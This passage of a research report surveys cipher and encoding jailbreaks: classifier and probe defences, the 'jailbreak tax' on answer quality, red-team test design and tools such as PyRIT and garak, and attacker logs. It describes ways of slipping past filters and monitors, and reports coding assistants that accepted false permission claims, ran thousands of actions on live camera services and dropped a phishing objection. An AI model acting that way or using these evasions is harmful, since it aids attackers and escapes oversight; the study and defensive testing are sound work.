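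Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. They used a larger model to check the answers, which made the system more expensive. To reduce the cost, they added a first stage that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal.

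In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the protected model's internal activity, a:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

where w and b are learned numbers and σ turns the result into a probability. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. When the probe's score is high enough, which happened with about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores.

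Like the probes that detected harm in enciphered conversations, this probe can use whatever the protected model has decoded. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the separate classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

Human testers attacked all four designs. In this comparison, a jailbreak is high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

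| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Test queries | Relative compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a lot of computation. Anthropic says it uses about 1% as much as running Claude Opus 4. The company also says the system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's, comparing 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the reduction from that rate is about a third.

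The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks. If each query had the same independent chance of success, the chance of seeing one jailbreak or none would still be about 12%. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through the series.

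The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The paid testers also found none for the two-stage system without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. If a bounty programme finds no successful attacks, that is therefore limited evidence about what stronger attackers could do. The study does not report separate results for codes missing from the training data.

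Classifiers protect only the traffic that passes through them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 contractors had access to Claude through a setting that turned off the blocking and logging of flagged messages, so they did not need to encode prompts to get past the filters.

### Blocking all encoded text

An operator could reject anything that looks encoded. For the cooking chatbot, this would block few legitimate requests, since hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a recipe in Base64. For a general assistant, it would interfere with ordinary work. Programmers use Base64 to put images in web pages and attachments in emails, and security analysts decode suspicious strings to find out what malicious software does. Students learn about ciphers, hobbyists solve puzzles, and some people invent languages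 for fun. A safety filter has already blocked one harmless encoded message, Sweigart's question in ROT13.

A low average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals of harmless encoded messages. If one message in 2,000 were harmless and encoded, a system could refuse all of these and still have a refusal rate of only 0.05%. Similarly, in Sharma and colleagues' tests, their second system barely affected ordinary traffic but wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, compared with 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU exam. This is another reason to measure refusals of harmless encoded requests separately, as Zhang and colleagues did.

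For prompts in rare languages, DecipherGuard's approach is better than blocking them outright. It translates each prompt and checks its meaning, so a Zulu speaker with a harmless question may still get an answer.

The same principle could work for codes if operators treated unusual text as a reason to look closer. A low ratio of characters to tokens could send a prompt to a decoder, or to a guard with enough time to work through it, and the operator could refuse only text that is harmful or that nobody can read. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* suggested using perplexity filters this way in 2023, and Anthropic's two-stage system works similarly. This approach would take more computation per flagged message than a ban, but few messages would need it. Attackers could also get around a ban by switching to codes made of ordinary words, but programmers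 and puzzle solvers could not avoid it that way.

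## How much answer quality an encoded prompt costs

An encoded prompt can get past every safeguard and still produce a bad answer. Suppose the user of the cooking chatbot sends the bread question in a difficult code, and neither the filters nor the refusal training stops it. The model must still decode the question, work out a recipe and perhaps write it in the same code. If a mistake in any of these steps turns 10 grams of salt into 100, the bread will be inedible, but a tester would probably still count the reply as a successful jailbreak.

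Researchers call this loss of answer quality the jailbreak tax. If it were large and consistent, encoded prompts would be less dangerous than their success rates suggest.

### Replies that comply without helping

Yong and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 answered 43% of harmful requests in Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce that result and found that the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. They blamed the way researchers score replies, since many earlier evaluations counted any reply without a refusal as a success. In their own method, a language model judges three things, which a formula combines:

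score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 0 or 1. Detail and convincingness are rated from 1 to 5, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply that gives little detail (2) but sounds fairly convincing (4) scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. Gibberish scores 0, the same as a refusal.

To check the method, five paid raters scored 1,361 replies on the same scale. A program that only searched for refusal phrases scored the replies 0.48 too high on average, while the new method was off by about 0.01.

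Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks on 313 harmful requests with three models, and most jailbreaks scored poorly. A low score can mean that the model refused, so they ran two more tests in which refusals should play no part. In one, they sent the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. In the other, they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless questions from the MMLU exam with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that avoided the most refusals on ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers. Unusual encodings seemed to reduce answer quality especially, though they offer this only as an impression.

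The correlation may partly reflect how they counted refusals. They searched for refusal phrases, a method they had just shown to be unreliable. A code that no model can read would produce few such phrases and very bad answers, so it would look like a jailbreak that works but greatly lowers answer quality, even though it doesn't work at all.

### Defining the tax

A judge can tell whether an answer is specific and convincing, but not always whether it is correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, jailbroke the models, and scored the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing refusal training and reworded school maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs.

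They define the tax as the share of normal accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

The measured loss in accuracy depends on whether unanswered questions count. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right, but when the questions are encoded, it answers only 50 and gets 36 of those right. Nikolić and colleagues count only answered questions, so the jailbroken accuracy is 36 / 50, or 72%, and the tax is (80 − 72) / 80 = 10%. If unanswered questions count as wrong, the accuracy is 36% and the loss is (80 − 36) / 80 = 55%. An attacker can use the lower figure to judge how far to trust an answer, and the higher one to judge how much they can get out of the model overall.

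With Llama 3.1 70B, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 91%. It was highest for PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewording the request until the target answers. Llama normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems, so a 91% tax means it solved about 8% under PAIR. Yet Souly and colleagues had found PAIR to be one of the most effective jailbreaks. Both results may be right, because an answer can be detailed and convincing but wrong. The second model may also change the maths problem itself when rewording it.

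None of the eight attacks used a cipher. The closest to one was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which reduced Llama's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most damaging attack reduced accuracy by 26%. Nikolić and colleagues saw no sign that the loss was smaller for larger models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, or greater for harder problems.

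### What random codes and disguised answers cost

Huang and colleagues had already found a similar loss for ciphers when they gave models the MMLU exam in random codes. They also compared the exam scores with the attack's success rate, which rises and then falls as the codes get harder. In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the most effective code for an attacker reduced the model's ability but fell well short of eliminating it.

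When each model in a family was prompted in the code most effective against it, the stronger model scored higher on the MMLU exam. Huang and colleagues infer that an attacker gets more knowledgeable answers from a stronger model. This seems likely, although MMLU tests harmless knowledge.

Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, relative losses of 34% and 56%. The lower score is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers were more worried by the difference between the two attacks, because it suggests that attackers can find others that reduce accuracy less.

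### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on five Claude models

The most detailed evidence about ciphers comes from *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which four Anthropic researchers published in May 2026. They collected 28 jailbreaks from bug bounties, government red teams and academic papers. Nineteen use a cipher, and the rest use methods such as role-play and prompt injection. The researchers applied each jailbreak to five multiple-choice tests of harmless biology and general science, and gave the resulting prompts to five Claude models. They ran Opus 4.6 twice, once at maximum thinking effort.

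For every jailbreak, and for the plain questions, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score. One told the model to reason step by step, for example, and another told it to decode everything first. They calculated the relative loss over all questions, counting a failure to decode as a wrong answer. This gives larger losses than Nikolić and colleagues' method of calculating the jailbreak tax.

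The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the five tests. The last column shows the average relative loss across all five. WMDP tests biosecurity knowledge.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, plain | GPQA Diamond, jailbroken | WMDP biology, plain | WMDP biology, jailbroken | Average loss, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 82.2 | 55.1 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2 | 51.4 | 85.5 | 73.8 | 24.3% |
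| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 86.4 | 77.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9 | 70.9 | 88.7 | 83.5 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 7.7% |

The loss in answer quality shrank steadily as the models improved. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 with plain questions. An attacker who loses some quality to a cipher may therefore still get better answers than an older model would give in plain English.

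Most of the remaining 7.7% loss comes from one test, CloningScenarios, which asks about long DNA-cloning procedures. On that test, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored 97.0% with plain prompts and 73.2% with encoded ones, a loss of about 25%. Its average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%. The plain scores on CloningScenarios are all multiples of 1/33, so the test presumably has 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points.

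These averages cover all 28 jailbreaks, including nine that don't use a cipher and that reduce answer quality only a little on every model above Haiku 4.5. The average loss for the 19 ciphers alone must therefore be higher. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, it would be only about 11% even if the other nine had caused no loss.

### Why some ciphers cost more

Better models lose less accuracy mainly because they can decode more ciphers. In transcripts from three models on GPQA Diamond, decoding success correlated with accuracy (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, including one that spells out letters as animal names. The stronger models lost almost no accuracy on Base64, Morse code or leetspeak. A few ciphers, such as one that replaces each letter with its position on a keyboard, remained hard for every model.

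Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from larger models, possibly because even a better model can't recover a question that an attack has garbled by rewording it. A cipher preserves the question exactly, so a model that decodes well loses nothing in decoding it.

Accuracy also tended to fall more when a jailbreak added more text. The rank correlation between added tokens and lost accuracy was 0.69 across the 28 jailbreaks and 0.59 among the ciphers alone. The researchers found no significant relationship between a prompt's perplexity and the loss, so the amount of decoding seems to matter more than how strange the code is. That fits the computational overload hypothesis as an explanation for bad answers, but it doesn't show why models fail to refuse.

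Jailbreaks reduced accuracy most on questions that need reasoning. The researchers ranked the tests by how much reasoning before answering improved models' accuracy on plain questions. The gain was 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and one point on WMDP. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. For the three strongest models, tests with larger reasoning gains generally had larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern, probably because it often failed to decode a question and so couldn't reason about it. The researchers call the result suggestive because it rests on only five tests.

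### How far to trust these numbers

Multiple-choice scores understate the loss in answer quality, because a model that could read nothing would still score about 25% on GPQA Diamond by guessing. Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, which is a relative loss of 39%, but it lost almost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

The tests also demanded less of the model than a real attack might. In half of the ten strategies, the model saw the answer options in plain English after it had reasoned, so it could rule out unlikely options even if it had misread the question. Its final answer was a single letter. Some of the jailbreaks make the model disguise its reply, but an attacker trying to hide long instructions from an output filter needs many correct encoded sentences. The earlier evidence on reasoning in ciphered text suggests that this is harder than decoding a question.

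An attacker has no answer key for a harmful question but can still choose among the ten strategies by comparing them on harmless questions first, as the researchers did. Keeping the best strategy is therefore less generous to the attacker than it may seem. The choice matters because no strategy was best in more than about a fifth of cases, and using the same one every time would have lowered most jailbreaks' scores by several points.

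The researchers tested only Claude models and asked only harmless questions. They expect other model families to show the same trend, and they assume that a cipher damages answers about dangerous biology as much as answers about ordinary biology. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the researchers didn't test them.

### Ciphers that get past a deployed classifier

A cipher that barely degrades a model's answers is still of little use to an attacker if the classifiers around the model block it. The Anthropic researchers therefore applied every jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests on three models, and had the company's latest deployed classifier judge each request together with the reply. Most jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier, whether or not they degraded the answers. These include most of the plain ciphers that Opus can read perfectly well.

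One cipher hides each letter's ASCII code inside an altered Fibonacci sequence, a series in which each term is the sum of the two before it. It did evade the classifier often, in 52% to 92% of cases depending on the model, but it reduced the model's capability by about a third. An attacker who relied on ciphers therefore had to accept worse answers to get past the classifier.

These rates come from 13 and 23 requests out of 25, so the true rates could be as low as about 34% and 75%. The researchers also counted an exchange as an evasion whenever the classifier did not block it. That would include exchanges where the model refused, or misread the cipher and wrote nonsense, leaving the classifier nothing to block. This cipher was hard for every model, so some of its evasions may be of that kind.

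Attacks without a cipher don't necessarily reduce answer quality as much. One such attack, which adds a machine-optimised string to a readable request, evaded the classifier at least 92% of the time and reduced capability by less than 5%.

### Longer tasks

Small losses in accuracy can add up over the steps of a task, as decoding errors do over a long message. If a model gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it succeeds about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy per step by 7.7%, to 87.7%, the model succeeds 27% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

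The Anthropic researchers ran a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse requests. The model worked as a research agent on 30 biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to other agents. At first it decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain English, which a monitor could read. The researchers then gave it examples of encoded reasoning and told it to teach the code to the other agents.

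Nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, reduced answer quality by an average of 40%. The loss was 1.7% with ROT13 and 60.7% with Morse code. The largest loss, 75.6%, came from a prompt injection that used no cipher, so the 40% average doesn't measure the effect of encoding alone.

The agent also kept slipping back into English, staying in code for only 27.5% of its turns with one cipher and 76.5% with another. An agent that always stayed in code might do worse because it would have to encode more of its work, but an attacker who put more effort into adapting the jailbreaks might get better results.

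### Safety cases that count on worse answers

The Anthropic researchers advise against discounting a jailbroken model's help in a risk assessment without testing the particular model, jailbreak and task. A developer could otherwise argue that even a successful jailbreak leaves the model too impaired to be much help with, say, a biological weapon. Such an argument might appear in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a stated level.

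Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could measure any loss in answer quality rather than assume it. In their scheme, a red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards). The developer records how much help each tester obtains and how many hours it takes, then estimates how many would-be attackers would put in that much time. A cipher that makes answers less helpful lowers the estimated risk, but only by as much as the graders observe. The scheme also requires the developer to estimate the risk if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

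Anthropic's July 2026 draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks similarly gives a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if only some of its outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out. This is sensible because a novice may not recognise the wrong answers that an expert can discard. A novice could still ask the same question in several codes and compare the answers. If each answer were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of three would be right 78% of the time. Errors on the same question are probably not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

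Any estimate of the quality lost to encoding also goes out of date quickly. A developer who measured a 33% loss on Haiku 4.5 and applied it to Opus 4.6 would have overestimated the protection about threefold, or about fourfold if it was thinking at maximum effort. The study predates Claude Fable 5.

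## How red teams test with encoded inputs, and what attackers use

The operator of the cooking chatbot may want to know how often an encoded question gets it to give a bread recipe. Sending one question in Base64 would show only whether this can happen, and most early demonstrations did no more than that. Measuring how often it happens takes a planned test, and most of the planning goes into ruling out other reasons for a refusal or an answer.

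### Running a test

The testers start by choosing requests, say 100 questions about bread. They send each one in plain English to find out which ones the chatbot already answers. If it answers 15, the testers drop those or report them separately, because the chatbot didn't need an encoding to answer them.

The red team then chooses the codes. Some should be well known and some should be new, such as a random alphabet that a program generates on the day of the test, so that the developer can't have trained the model on it in advance.

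Each code also has to preserve the message. According to its documentation, garak, a free testing program from NVIDIA, drops any character missing from its table when it encodes text in Morse code, and keeps only letters when it uses the NATO alphabet, in which b becomes "Bravo". In the NATO alphabet, "Should I bake bread at 220 degrees?" would lose its number, so a model that decoded the rest perfectly still couldn't answer properly.

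The testers also need controls, which here include harmless questions about soup.

| Question | Form | What the replies show |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | Plain English | How often the chatbot refuses without an attack |
| Bread | Plain English, inside the attack's instructions | How much the instructions achieve without the code |
| Bread | Encoded | How often the attack works |
| Soup | Encoded | Whether the chatbot can read the code, and whether it refuses everything written in it |

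The testers need the soup questions to compare a known code fairly with a new one. Suppose the chatbot gives a recipe for 5 of 100 bread questions in Base64 and 20 of 100 in the new alphabet. Its replies to the soup questions show that it understood 95 of them in Base64 and 50 in the new alphabet. If bread questions are as easy to read as soup questions, the attack works on about 5% of the Base64 questions that the chatbot understands and 40% of those in the new alphabet. That gap would suggest that the developer had patched Base64 but left the underlying weakness in place. But if the chatbot understood hardly any soup questions in the new alphabet, the testers could learn nothing about its refusal training from a low success rate there.

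Before testing, the testers fix the number of tries and record the model's version, its tools and whether it can reason before answering. Rivasseau's random codes no longer worked when used alone once reasoning was on, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the reasoning setting. Results can also change between runs. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts from their competition that worked only some of the time.

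If the model's replies are encoded, testers decode them before judging them. An ordinary program is more reliable for this than a language model, which might repair garbled instructions while decoding them and make the attack look more effective than it was.

The report should give the number of replies of each kind and some measure of uncertainty. This matters most when an attack never succeeds. If n independent requests all fail, the highest success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with the result (at the usual 95% level) is the solution of

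(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

A model that resists all ten encoded prompts in a test may still fail on about a quarter of such prompts, because the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 26%. If it resists 100 prompts without a failure, the bound falls to about 3%.

### One set of replies, six success rates

The testers still have to decide what to count. Suppose they send the 100 bread questions in one code and get 40 refusals, 30 unintelligible replies, 10 replies that only repeat the decoded question, and 20 recipes. Trying each question twice more raises the number of questions with at least one recipe to 35. A different code, tried once, produces recipes for 12 questions on which the first code had failed.

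| What the testers count | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes on the first try | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| The same, leaving out replies that nobody can understand | 20 of 70 | 29% |
| Recipes and repeated questions | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Recipes from either code | 32 of 100 | 32% |
| Recipes in any of three tries | 35 of 100 | 35% |
| Everything except refusals | 60 of 100 | 60% |

The chatbot is the same in every row. The rate over many tries is useful for estimating what a persistent attacker could achieve, and the rate for a particular code is useful for deciding whether to block it. The 60% figure has little use because half of the replies it counts are unintelligible.

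Comparisons between attacks are unreliable when some attacks get more tries than others. Chu and colleagues collected one reply per question for most of their 17 attacks, including Base64. For an attack that changes the settings a model uses to choose its words, they collected 50 replies per question and counted a success if any worked. That attack had an average success rate of 68%, compared with 12% for Base64, but some of the difference may come from the extra 49 replies.

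Pooling can also hide which part of an attack works. If a tester reports that "obfuscation" succeeded on 32% of requests, a developer can't tell whether to fix the handling of Base64, Zulu or misspelled words.

### Automatic judges

A test with several codes, models and tries soon produces tens of thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so most testers use a language model as the judge. Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether each reply did more than restate the question, whether it gave the attacker what they wanted, and whether it contained any of the requested content. A reply counted as a successful attack only if it passed all three checks, which ruled out the common case where the model decodes the question, writes it out and stops.

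Three people then labelled 640 replies, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority on 94.84%. That is good agreement, but it leaves 33 replies that the judge got wrong, and errors at that rate can swamp a rare success. If t is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of other replies that it wrongly counts, then

measured rate = t × s + (1 − t) × f.

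Take a judge with s = 95% and f = 5%. An attack that really works 60% of the time gets a measured rate of 59%, which is close enough. An attack that works 2% of the time gets 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. Testers who have checked a sample by hand can estimate s and f and reverse the formula:

t = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

For the weak attack, this gives (6.8 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 2%. The correction's accuracy depends on the sample, which should consist of replies to encoded prompts because a judge that is reliable on fluent English may do worse on half-decoded text. Chu and colleagues drew their sample from all their attacks.

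Language models are much less reliable at naming the method behind an attack. Schulhoff and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort 1,000 competition prompts by type, and it agreed with their labels about 75% of the time. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2026), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques used in conversations where a jailbreak had succeeded. On average, it found only 22% of the broad technique families that human annotators had marked, or 26% when its instructions listed the techniques.

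GPT-5 did better when it only had to decide whether the user was attempting a jailbreak, recognising 65.9% of 91 successful attacks without the list and 78.0% with it. The test contained no innocent conversations, though, so the higher figure could partly reflect a greater tendency to call anything a jailbreak. The poor labelling is a reason to be cautious about statistics on how common encoded prompts are, because a company that used a language model to count the encoded attacks in its traffic could easily miss most of them.

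### Encodings in open tools

Testers rarely need to write their own encoders. PyRIT, an open toolkit from Microsoft, has components called converters that change a prompt before it is sent. Microsoft's own red team has used the toolkit in more than 100 operations. Microsoft's *Converters* documentation page lists 82 converters, 63 of which turn text into other text. These include Base64, Morse code, braille, invisible characters and translation, as well as some that don't encode anything, such as one that changes the tense.

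The page uses a harmless request, "tell me how to cut down a tree", which becomes "gryy zr ubj gb phg qbja n gerr" in ROT13. Another converter keeps only the first letter of each word and produces "t m h t c d a t". No rule can recover the original sentence from those letters, so a model that replied with advice on cutting down trees would be guessing. A tester who averaged the results from both converters would be mixing the model's ability to decode with its ability to guess.

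Testers can stack PyRIT's converters, and the order matters. One example rewords the request and then puts dashes between the letters. In the opposite order, the rewording model would receive text that already had dashes in it. Testers can also apply converters to replies, for example to decode them or translate them back into English. The examples have no scorer, so PyRIT marks their results "undetermined" rather than counting any reply as a success.

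Default settings can change what a test measures. Microsoft's reference for PyRIT's converters describes an option, off by default, that adds a description of the Atbash cipher, an encoded example and an instruction to communicate only in the cipher. With the option on, the test resembles the one in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, where such additions often mattered as much as the cipher. The Atbash converter also substitutes digits as well as letters, turning 123 into 876, so PyRIT's "Atbash" may differ slightly from the version in a paper. Another converter, borrowed from garak, wraps encoded text in a request to decode it and picks the wording at random unless the tester specifies it.

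In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) packaged some of these methods into an AI Red Teaming Agent, which runs a recommended set of attacks sorted into easy, moderate and difficult. Expert users can combine attacks, for instance by applying ROT13 to a Base64 string. The Base64 encoding of "bread", YnJlYWQ=, then becomes LaWyLJD=. This is still valid Base64, but a filter that only decodes Base64 gets nonsense.

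NVIDIA's automatic scanner, garak, has more than 190 probes, each of which tests for one weakness. It can run them on a bare model or on a complete application with its filters. About twenty probes cover encodings, and they come in two versions that measure very different things.

The older version of the probe sends encoded text and checks whether the model's reply contains the decoded text. Repeating the text may itself be harmful if it is a slur or malicious web code, but if the text is ordinary, a match shows only that the model can decode it. The small models that recovered nearly every Base64 message in Tailor and colleagues' test would presumably do badly on this probe because they decode so well. The newer version encodes an instruction and checks whether the model acts on it, which is much closer to a jailbreak test. It appears to be off by default.

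One of these newer probes is useful as a control. It asks the model to decode an instruction in quoted-printable, an email format that leaves plain English letters unchanged, so the instruction is already readable. According to garak's documentation, this tests whether the request to decode has an effect of its own. The SelfCipher attack, which announces a cipher and then uses plain English, raised the same question.

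The probes also cover fewer distinct codes than the list suggests. Base16 and hexadecimal are separate probes for the same code, differing only in whether letters are capitalized, and "bread" is 6272656164 in both. Three of the Base64 probe's four encoding functions produce the same string for "How do I bake bread?", and the fourth only adds a line break. Unless the program removes duplicates, a tester who counts the four results as separate attempts overestimates how much was tested.

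A tool's settings also determine how many replies the tester collects. The sample configuration on NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* page requests three replies to each prompt and sets a threshold of 0.5 on a detector's score. If 100 prompts produce 300 replies and 30 of those are harmful, 10% of replies are harmful, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The sample also leaves the random seed unset, so a repeat run can give a different result.

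These tools include many encodings partly because encodings take little effort to prepare. Chu and colleagues counted the preparation time for a Base64 or Zulu prompt as zero, whereas the computer search for adversarial suffixes took an average of 36 hours for their 160 questions. The Zulu prompts were also short, averaging 38 tokens, compared with 677 for the role-play and similar prompts they collected from the internet. A long list of encodings in a scanner is therefore weak evidence that encodings are especially dangerous.

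### Competitions, bounties and lists of risks

Competitions show what people try when they can choose any method, but the rules influence the choice. In the 2023 competition that Schulhoff and colleagues ran, more than 2,800 people competed for $37,500 in prizes. Most challenges asked them to make a model print a fixed phrase, so a program could check success without anyone producing harmful text. Some challenges banned words from that phrase, which gave contestants a reason to disguise them, and one, which nobody solved, allowed only emojis. Contestants had less reason to encode anything in challenges without a filter, and the scoring favoured short prompts, which discouraged ciphers that need a long explanation.

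Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack Minerva, an Italian model with 7 billion parameters, for two hours each. The students' 1,364 conversations often combined several techniques, so one conversation can count in more than one row below.

| Technique | Conversations | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading examples, false premises or gradual escalation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
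| Role-play and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families of technique. With counts this small, its lead over a plain request could easily be chance. The family also includes paraphrasing and instructions hidden in documents, and a model of this size may not be able to read many codes. The result shows that obfuscation was a poor choice for students attacking Minerva, but it doesn't show that the same would be true against a stronger model.

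Specialists attacking stronger models use ciphers much more often. Anthropic's researchers tested a collection of jailbreaks, drawn partly from bug bounties, and about two-thirds of them used a cipher. Bounty hunters often face classifiers that check every message for signs of, say, weapons chemistry, so they have a strong reason to make their messages unreadable. The collection doesn't show how common ciphers are among all attempts, because the researchers chose which jailbreaks to include.

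OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models, which companies use to plan security work. According to the security company PurpleSec, the 2025 edition lists encoding under prompt injection (LLM01) as a way to get a prompt injection or jailbreak past input filters. Another vendor, Respan, reports that prompt injection kept that number in the edition of 3 August 2026. garak labels its encoding probes with the same number, so a company can trace a failed probe to an entry on the list.

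NIST classifies attacks by their presumed cause, which gives testers more reason to try new encodings than OWASP's broader heading does. A company using OWASP's heading could run a few Base64 probes and consider the risk tested.

### What attackers' prompt logs contain

Until recently, there was little public evidence of what criminals, as opposed to testers, typed into AI models. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, described a large collection of files left behind by people using AI for attacks and fraud. The files include prompt logs from computers running coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in them. Usually, the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

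Users repeatedly claimed to own the equipment they wanted to attack, or described the work as a bug bounty or as capture the flag, a legal hacking contest with practice targets. One Chinese-speaking operator kept using the contest label while the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions on live surveillance-camera services in two sessions. Another user saved a note in the assistant's memory that all targets were approved in advance, so he did not have to repeat the claim in each session.

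A bulk-mail operator overcame an assistant's objection with one false claim. The assistant had warned that his messages, which told strangers their accounts were being updated, were close to phishing. He replied that the addresses belonged to former users of his site. The assistant then dropped its objection and offered an explanation for the file names, which contradicted his claim.

The operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus divided an attack among more than a dozen AI agents and described each task in neutral words, so that no agent had the full plan. An encoded prompt, by contrast, works only if the model understands the harmful request. A safeguard that could decode every cipher would not help against the Hephaestus method, because the task descriptions are not encoded.

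Safeguards sometimes got in the way. Assistants asked for proof of authorisation, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website. A man who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions met growing resistance as he developed a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but by then he had the basic tool. When a model refused to help a Spanish-speaking operator look for flaws in an app on the messaging service Telegram, he switched to an uncensored model, so he had no need to disguise his requests with a cipher.

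SecuriTricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) summarises similar evidence, taken from attack traffic rather than from attackers' own computers. Several operators had apparently told a model that their targets were part of a contest or a hunt for known flaws, and the model copied that description into passwords and other fields of the attack code. The report is only a short summary, and its method can detect only attackers whose cover story ends up in the code, so it might miss encoded requests.

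SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a case in which a researcher demonstrated an attack with encrypted instructions on Grok, not an observed crime.

### What the logs leave out

The Talos collection consists of files that hackers accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so it is not a random sample of attackers. Attackers careful enough to encode their prompts may also be careful enough to protect their logs, so the collection may underrepresent encoded prompts. This bias can't be total, because Talos found some skilled operators in the collection.

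The post also gives no figures for how many logs Talos examined or how often each method appeared. It describes about a dozen operators in some detail. If those were a random sample and none of them used encoding, the formula for tests with no successes gives an upper limit of about 22% for the share of such attackers who do. The full collection is larger and might reduce that limit, but nobody outside Talos can calculate by how much. Talos ruled out only "sophisticated" encoding, so some attackers may have used misspelled keywords or an occasional Base64 string.

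The type of crime also affects how well a false claim of permission works. Nearly all the cases involve hacking, fraud or spam, and most of the hacking tasks resemble legitimate security work. Developers want their models to help professionals who test systems with permission, but a model usually can't check whether a user has it, so a false claim is easy to make and hard to refute. The same claim would probably work less well against a classifier that blocks detailed help with chemical weapons whatever the user's stated purpose. The logs contain little evidence of what people try in that area.

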